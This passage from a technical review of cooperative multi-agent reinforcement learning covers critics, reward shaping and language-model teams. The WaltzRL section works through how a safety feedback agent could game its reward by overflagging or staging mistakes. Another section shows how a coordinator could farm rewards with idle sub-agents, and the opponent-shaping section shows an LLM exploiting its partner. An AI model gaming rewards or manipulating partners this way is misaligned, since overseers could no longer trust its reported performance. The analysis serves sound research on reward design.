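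The study by McAlinden and colleagues is the closest test of a critic with unfamiliar partners, but it compared two centralised critics and did not include a decentralised one.

### When a teammate stops cooperating

A robot may also stop doing its part because it has broken down. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of unresponsive partners in a simple prediction game. At each step, four agents choose actions and predict the others' simultaneous actions. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the team's score. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step.

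The researchers trained teams of four with IPPO, then replaced two members with agents that followed fixed rules. They repeated the test with agents that received no observations. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

| Type of agent | With training partners | With two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
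| Memory only | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Neither | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Even agents with no information did well with their training partners, because the team had agreed on simple patterns of action. When two partners were replaced, every type of team lost about half its score. The agents that could observe their neighbours did no better than those that could not, which suggests they had learned to ignore what they saw. However, some of the loss may have come from the replacements predicting badly, because the score counts every agent's predictions.

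The same kind of network can learn to respond to its partners. Agents with memory learned to follow the action cycles of two fixed-rule partners when trained alongside them from the start, with the cycles beginning at a random point in each episode, but agents without observations failed. Including unresponsive partners in training therefore seems a promising way to prepare a team for a breakdown. The experiment used neither a centralised critic nor reward shaping, so it shows that these problems can arise without either method, but not whether either would help.

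A hostile teammate is more dangerous than a broken one because it can choose the action that does the most damage. Work on this threat goes back at least to a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, which *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) lists. In the Climb Game, if agent 1 has already committed to an action when its partner fails, the damage depends heavily on the type of failure.

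| Agent 1's action | Partner cooperates | Partner acts at random (average) | Partner is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −6.33 | −30 |
| C | 5 | 3.67 | 0 |

The best joint outcome, A with A, is also the most exposed to a partner's failure. If the partner turns hostile in more than one episode in six, agent 1 does better on average by playing C. If the partner instead sometimes acts at random, the threshold is 37.5%. Shaping advice that helps a team reach A with A therefore raises both its normal score and its possible loss. A centralised critic trained only with cooperative partners would not correct this, because it would learn that A is worth 11.

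### Teams whose members never change

Cross-play is irrelevant for a team that is always deployed together and never changes, but few teams stay fixed for long. Two agents that both pull the left lever will score 1 for as long as neither changes, even if other teams pull the right one. Training them to work with unfamiliar partners could lower their score, as choosing the third lever does.

When a robot breaks down, engineers can copy its policy onto a new machine, and the team keeps its conventions. They cannot do this if they have lost the policy or if the new robot comes from another supplier. Suppose each of three robots always goes to the landmark its training run assigned it. A replacement from another run has a one-in-three chance of going to the landmark the missing robot covered, and in a team of ten the chance is one in ten. Real agents may do better, because those in the 2026 audit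 by Tessera and colleagues seemed to take account of their partners on this task. But in the audit, these agents worked only with the partners they had trained with.

Retraining causes a similar problem. If engineers train a new version from scratch and install it on a few robots at a time, robots running the old and new versions have to work together until the update is complete. In the two-lever game, a new run has an even chance of choosing the other lever, and if it does, every mixed pair fails. Updating all the robots at once avoids the problem. Continuing to train the old policies may preserve their conventions, but the engineers would still need to check by pairing the old and new versions in a cross-play test.

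Engineers cannot retrain the people who work alongside a team of agents. In an Overcooked example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions tries to cook tomato soup. The agent ignored the person's plan and added onions, which made the soup worthless. It had trained with a varied set of partners, but this did not help because all of them had aimed for the highest score, which meant making onion soup.

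People may also read the same action differently. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much players in Hanabi rely on conventions. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared it with how often such plays actually failed. If players should fail 40% of the time on literal information but fail only 15% of the time, the gap of 25 points suggests that they were reading more into the hints. (A partner who simply chooses to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap.)

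The gap was 1.6 points for the first level of off-belief learning, which avoids conventions by design, 21.7 for the fifth level, and 26.2 for human players. The largest difference came from hints that touched one card but led the player to play another. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for the fifth-level agents, which rarely made such plays. The agents were stronger players, averaging 24.16 points per game compared with 18.52 for the people, but a person who gave one of these hints could not count on such an agent to understand it. The human players came from an online community that teaches its own conventions, so other people might differ from the agents in other ways.

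Fukushima and Puphal also stopped agents from making plays that relied on a particular convention. Blocking one kind of play reduced the team's score little more than blocking equally common plays at random, partly because the agents made the blocked plays later in other situations. Blocking several kinds together reduced the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each kind separately added up to only 0.77. An overseer who bans one obscure signal therefore cannot assume that the team has stopped using the information it carried.

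## Teams of language models trained with shared critics and shaped rewards

Researchers have begun to train several language models as a team, for example to write a program together. The models can write almost anything to each other, unlike Hanabi players, who can pass information only through a few kinds of hint. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats such a team as a Dec-POMDP. Each agent's observation is a prompt, its action is a complete reply, and the team receives one reward once every agent has replied. An episode lasts a few turns of conversation.

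### A whole message as one action

Designers could treat each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. A 500-token reply would then take 500 steps, and a reward for half a sentence would carry little information. Treating the whole reply as one action avoids these problems, but the number of possible actions becomes enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ different ten-token replies.

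The agent never has to list them, because it writes a reply one token at a time. The probability of reply $a_i$ after history $h_i$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_i(a_i; h_i) = \prod_{\mu} \pi_i\big(a_i^{\mu};\, h_i, a_i^{<\mu}\big),$$

where $a_i^{<\mu}$ stands for the tokens before token $\mu$. The training program can therefore use the same policy update as for a robot, and a successful reply makes all of its tokens more likely.

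A critic for such a team has a harder prediction to make than one for the landmark task, because it must estimate the final score from all the prompts and replies so far, which may run to thousands of words. Engineers therefore typically need another language model as the critic. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that centralised critics do not scale well to such large sets of observations and actions, and left the critic out of their own method.

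### Comparing answers within a group

Their algorithm, MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation), compares several attempts at the same task. The team produces $G$ joint answers, and the program subtracts the group's average return from each one's return:

$$\hat A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)}.$$

Suppose two agents summarise a post four times and their joint answers score 1, 3, 2 and 2. Subtracting the average of 2 gives advantages of −1, 1, 0 and 0. Both agents become more likely to write what they wrote in the second attempt, even if one agent's half was poor and the other's made up for it, so the credit assignment problem remains.

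*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes MAGRPO as an older decentralised policy gradient with a baseline taken from the group. Each answer contributes to its own baseline, which, in a group of $G$ answers, multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction. In the Climb Game, MAGRPO would therefore push randomly choosing agents towards C, as accurate critics do.

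Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on two writing tasks. In the first, two small models summarised the same Reddit post without communicating, one in a short paragraph and the other in detail. In the second, each model wrote half of the introduction to a scientific paper, working from its abstract. The reward combined the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words such as "therefore". The table gives returns as a percentage of the scale.

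| Method | Return, summaries | Return, introductions | Response time, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 36.7 | 44.9 | 6.6 s |
| Two models in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 | 2.1 s |
| Second model reads the first's text | 21.7 | 87.7 | 4.3 s |
| One round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 4.3 s |
| MAGRPO | 94.5 | 93.1 | 2.1 s |

MAGRPO's agents wrote in parallel, so they were as fast as the untrained pair. The scores are weaker evidence about the quality of the writing. Only MAGRPO was trained on the reward that the table reports, while the other methods relied on prompts. On the summaries, its largest gain over a single model was in the length score, at 98.7% compared with 43.8%. None of the three measures checks whether a summary is accurate, so two fluent but inaccurate summaries could score well. Liu and colleagues describe the measures as simple approximations of what a fuller reward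 model might evaluate.

Group comparison becomes less reliable in longer conversations. After the first turn, each attempt has its own history, and *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that the usual comparison does not account for this. For example, the first turn might leave one attempt with a nearly working program and another with a broken one. If the agents then write equally useful second replies but the attempts score 5 and 1, with an average of 3, one reply receives an advantage of 2 and the other −2. Such errors cancel out over many groups, but they make each update noisier. A critic that had processed both conversations could predict scores of 5 and 1, which would give both replies an advantage of zero.

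Researchers have tried several fixes that do not need a critic. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) groups samples by agent and turn, and reports 96.0–99.5% accuracy on planning tasks, up from 14–47%. It describes the gain as overcoming a limit of single-agent training, so some of the gain may come from having a second agent rather than from the grouping. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes work in which plain group comparison was unstable with several agents, and normalising each agent's advantages separately restored convergence. It also lists a method, related to the difference reward, that rewards each agent with its Shapley value, which is the average difference the agent makes when agents join the team in different orders.

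### Centralised and decentralised critics for conversations

Another repair is to sample afresh at every turn, with $K$ joint answers to the first prompts, $K$ continuations of each resulting conversation, and so on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, calculate that $n$ agents then write

$$\frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}$$

replies for a task of $H$ turns. For two agents, four turns and four samples at a time, that is 680 replies, compared with 8 for a single conversation. Their theory says this cuts the variance of the first turn's update by a factor of $K^H$, or 256. But it treats the final branches as independent, although many of them share the same early messages, so the real reduction would be smaller.

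Because of these costs, Liu and colleagues returned to using critics. They built one version with a centralised critic, which processes both agents' conversations, and one with a decentralised critic for each agent. They compared both with MAGRPO on the two writing tasks, on coding and on building in the video game Minecraft. According to the paper's slides, the writing tasks had one turn, coding had two and Minecraft had four.

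On the writing tasks, where the reward comes immediately and reflects small improvements, all three methods did about equally well. On the coding and Minecraft tasks, the version with a centralised critic did best. MAGRPO needed substantially more samples, and the version with decentralised critics failed to converge.

These results differ from those on small test problems such as Dec-Tiger, where decentralised critics often did as well as centralised ones or better. The difference probably arises because the team's score is much harder to predict from one side of a conversation, so the centralised critic's better accuracy outweighed any extra noise.

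*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) presents BCMAAC, a method that gives each agent a small network to summarise what the agent knows about the task and its partner. During training, this network also learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions, using correct answers from the simulator. The centralised critic estimates value from the two agents' summaries instead of their full conversations. Each agent keeps its summarising network at deployment, where the network uses only local information.

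Chen and colleagues tested BCMAAC on six two-agent tasks. In Bridge Building, agents on opposite sides of a gap must find out which pillars are safe to build near. In Filesystem Wrangling, one agent can only read files and the other can only change them. The table gives average success rates or, for the two web-search tasks, how well the answers matched the correct ones.

| Task | One trained agent | Team with a centralised critic | Team with BCMAAC |
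|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Gathering | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Bridge Building | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Cross-Lingual Gathering (web) | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Multi-Source Gathering (web) | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Stateful Tool | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Filesystem Wrangling | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

BCMAAC did best on every task, and versions with only one of the two kinds of prediction scored between it and the ordinary centralised critic. BCMAAC also gives the agents extra information when they act, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic. Some test sets are also very small, apparently three maps for Bridge Building and seven for Resource Gathering. The main results count completed bridges but not how often the agents built near a dangerous pillar, so they are evidence of better coordination but not of greater safety.

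### When dividing the work pays

On two of the six tasks, a single agent beat the team with an ordinary centralised critic. In Filesystem Wrangling, the agent that edits files has to wait for its partner to find them and report back, so a second agent adds a handover without saving time. Rewarding a model for handing work to sub-agents could encourage this kind of pointless division of work.

Suppose a coordinating model receives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0.5 for every sub-agent it launches. It can earn as much by launching 20 idle sub-agents as by solving the task. Rewarding only finished subtasks helps little, because the coordinator can create trivial ones. Like the loitering bonus in the landmark task, both schemes reward a sign of progress that agents can produce without getting closer to completing the task.

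A penalty for elapsed time avoids this. Suppose the job takes one agent 12 minutes, or 6 minutes if three sub-agents work in parallel and the coordinator combines their results. With a penalty of 0.5 points per minute, the coordinator scores 4 by working alone and 7 by dividing the work. Idle sub-agents would not shorten the job, so they would not raise the score, and a small penalty for each one would lower it. In Filesystem Wrangling, the same time penalty would favour a single agent whenever handovers took more time than they saved.

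### WaltzRL: two agents trained for safety

In some language-model teams, the "critic" is a teammate that writes comments and does not estimate value. In *ACC-Collab* (2024), for example, Estornell, Yao and colleagues train an actor-agent and a critic-agent to improve answers through dialogue.

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, in which one agent gives feedback on another's answers to make them safer. A conversation agent drafts an answer, and a feedback agent flags whether the draft is unsafe or an over-refusal. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request that looks harmful, such as "How can I steal someone's heart?" If the feedback agent raises either flag, it also writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its answer. The experiments allowed one round of advice. The system uses both agents at deployment.

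During training, a separate model called WildGuard judges each answer. The conversation agent's reward $R_c$ is 1 if the answer is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward has three parts:

$$R_f = 0.65\, R_{\text{improve}} R_{\text{label}} + 0.25\, R_{\text{label}} + 0.1\, R_{\text{format}}, \qquad R_{\text{improve}} = R_c(\text{revised}) - R_c(\text{draft}).$$

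$R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if both flags agree with the judge, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the program can read the output. $R_{\text{improve}}$ is 0 if there is no revision.

In the first of two training stages, only the feedback agent learns. In the second, both agents learn, and the program removes the separate label term because bad drafts become rare and the flags might otherwise overfit to good drafts. The program compares each reward with the batch average instead of using a critic to estimate value.

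Zhang and colleagues started both agents from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured unsafe answers on three sets of adversarial prompts and over-refusals on two sets of harmless ones. The table shows the averages and the results for one set of each kind.

| Method | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, average | Over-refusals, OR-Bench | Over-refusals, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
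| Original model with a safeguard | 16.0% | 9.0% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
| One model trained alone | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| One model trained alone, with a safeguard | 7.3% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Two untrained agents | 19.4% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.7% |
| Advice written from the correct labels | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 16.6% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

The safeguard, Llama Guard 4, replaces any answer it considers unsafe with a refusal, so it reduces unsafe answers but increases over-refusals. The model trained alone is the most informative baseline because it learned from the same reward as the conversation agent. Compared with that baseline, adding a trained feedback agent cut unsafe answers by more than two thirds but reduced over-refusals only from 8.6% to 7.6%.

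The content of the advice mattered too. Advice made of stock sentences based on the correct labels left over-refusals at 16.6%, perhaps because a model will answer a risky-looking request only if given a reason. Training both agents also helped. When Zhang and colleagues kept the conversation agent frozen throughout, unsafe answers rose to 5.1% and over-refusals to 14.2%.

### How WaltzRL's reward could be exploited

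Working through the possible cases shows what the feedback agent has an incentive to do. The table assumes readable output.

| Draft | Flags | Revised answer | Reward in stage 1 | Reward in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Right | Good | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bad | Right | Still bad | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Bad | Wrong | Any or none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good | Right | None | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Good | Wrong | Good or bad | 0.10 | 0.10 |

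Zhang and colleagues intend the improvement term to penalise advice that makes an answer worse. But the feedback agent gives advice on a good draft only if its flags are wrong, and $R_{\text{label}}$ then multiplies the penalty by zero. In the second stage, the agent therefore earns 0.10 whether it leaves a good draft alone or makes it worse. It can earn 0.75 by correctly flagging a bad draft, so it has an incentive to raise a flag when it is unsure whether a draft is good.

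The published figures are consistent with this incentive. On OR-Bench, the feedback agent intervened in 43.1% of cases after both training stages, compared with 29.9% when Zhang and colleagues left out the second. Its flags were right 60.6% of the time, slightly below the untrained agent's 63.9%. On general requests it intervened in only 6.7% of cases, compared with 42.6% for the untrained agent, so the problem seems limited to borderline prompts. Restoring a small label reward in the second stage would give the agent a reason to leave good drafts alone.

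The same reasoning casts doubt on one of the paper's ablations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the improvement term with the quality of the revised answer, and unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 8.4% while over-refusals fell from 7.6% to 6.7%. But when the flags are right and a revision follows, the draft must have scored 0, so the improvement equals the quality of the revised answer. If the rest of the formula stayed the same, the two rewards should differ only when there is no revision. The results may differ because of how the program handled those cases, or by chance.

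More rounds of advice would open another loophole, because spoiling an answer and then repairing it could earn a reward. Under the improvement term alone, the two steps would earn nothing overall, since the term is a change in potential. But the label condition removes the penalty for spoiling in the second stage, while repairing still earns 0.65, much like rewarding a cyclist for approaching the goal without penalising riding away. The experiments allowed only one round, so this problem could not appear. The current training procedure would weaken the incentive, because it credits each piece of advice only with the result of its own round.

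The two agents could also gain reward by staging mistakes if they shared their rewards, as they do in the paper's formal objective. In the second stage, a bad draft followed by a successful repair earns a combined reward of 1.75, while a good draft that needs no repair earns 1.10. The training program avoids this by giving each agent its own reward and by training the conversation agent on its first drafts as well as its revisions. The first drafts improved during the second stage, so there is no sign that the agents staged mistakes.

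The judge, WildGuard, is another weakness. It supplies both the training reward and the published safety scores, so any unsafe answer it misses counts as a success in both. The reward also does not measure whether an answer is useful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation. The conversation agent first refuses, then follows the advice to give a neutral overview of different opinions. Zhang and colleagues count this as a corrected over-refusal, although the new answer barely addresses the question. A second judge, or people rating a sample of answers, could show how often this happens.

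Zhang and colleagues checked for some side effects. The conversation agent's scores on general tests hardly changed. The largest reported drop on knowledge questions was from 34.8% to 33.8%, on a set of difficult science questions. They also tracked how often advice improved or worsened answers. But they used only fixed attack prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers who adapt to a system get stronger results. An attacker has to get past both agents, which should make attacks harder, but the two started from the same model and may share some weaknesses.

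### Influencing how a partner learns

In opponent shaping, one agent, the shaper, plays in a way that influences what another agent learns. Unlike reward shaping, it doesn't change the learning agent's reward function. The "opponent" may be a teammate. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters.

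One of the games was the stag hunt, in which each player chooses between stag and hare. Hunting stag gives the highest reward if both players choose it, while hunting hare gives a lower reward that does not depend on the partner's choice. The players chose 20 times per episode. In the baseline, each model learned after every episode and treated the other as a fixed part of the environment. Nine of ten training runs ended with both players hunting hare, the equilibrium with the lower reward, and the average reward was 1.30 per step.

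The researchers then turned one player into a shaper, which received a running count of earlier outcomes. It updated its policy only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward across them, while its partner still learned after every episode. All five runs ended with both players hunting stag, for an average reward of 3.96 each. If the shaper had made no difference and each run still had a 10% chance of ending this way, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 100,000.

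Over the longer horizon, the shaper can earn more in total by forgoing reward early on. Suppose stag gives each player 4 if both choose it and 0 to a player who chooses it alone, while hare gives 1. If the shaper hunts stag from the start and its partner joins in after two 20-round episodes, the shaper earns nothing for 40 rounds and 4 in each of the next 60. Its total is 240, compared with 100 for hunting hare throughout. A learner that optimises reward over only one episode at a time would stop hunting stag before its partner joined in.

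The two kinds of shaping can also work together. In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation but not its partner's. Every run then ended in cooperation, whereas ordinary learners always ended up exploiting each other. The choice of reward mattered, as it does for any bonus that is not potential-based. When the shaper instead received the sum of both players' rewards, the equilibrium shifted to one in which the shaper cooperated and its partner exploited it.

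With the ordinary rewards of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper used its influence to exploit its partner. It averaged a reward of 3.96 per step and its partner 0.10, compared with 1.00 each for two ordinary learners. Engineers can prevent this kind of influence by freezing an agent's policy before deployment, but an agent that keeps learning from its interactions remains exposed to it.

In these experiments, one small model played games with two choices and gave single-token replies. Deployed agents can exchange much richer messages, and Garcia Segura and colleagues note that signalling intentions or negotiating before a move could strengthen the shaper's influence, weaken it or change how it works.
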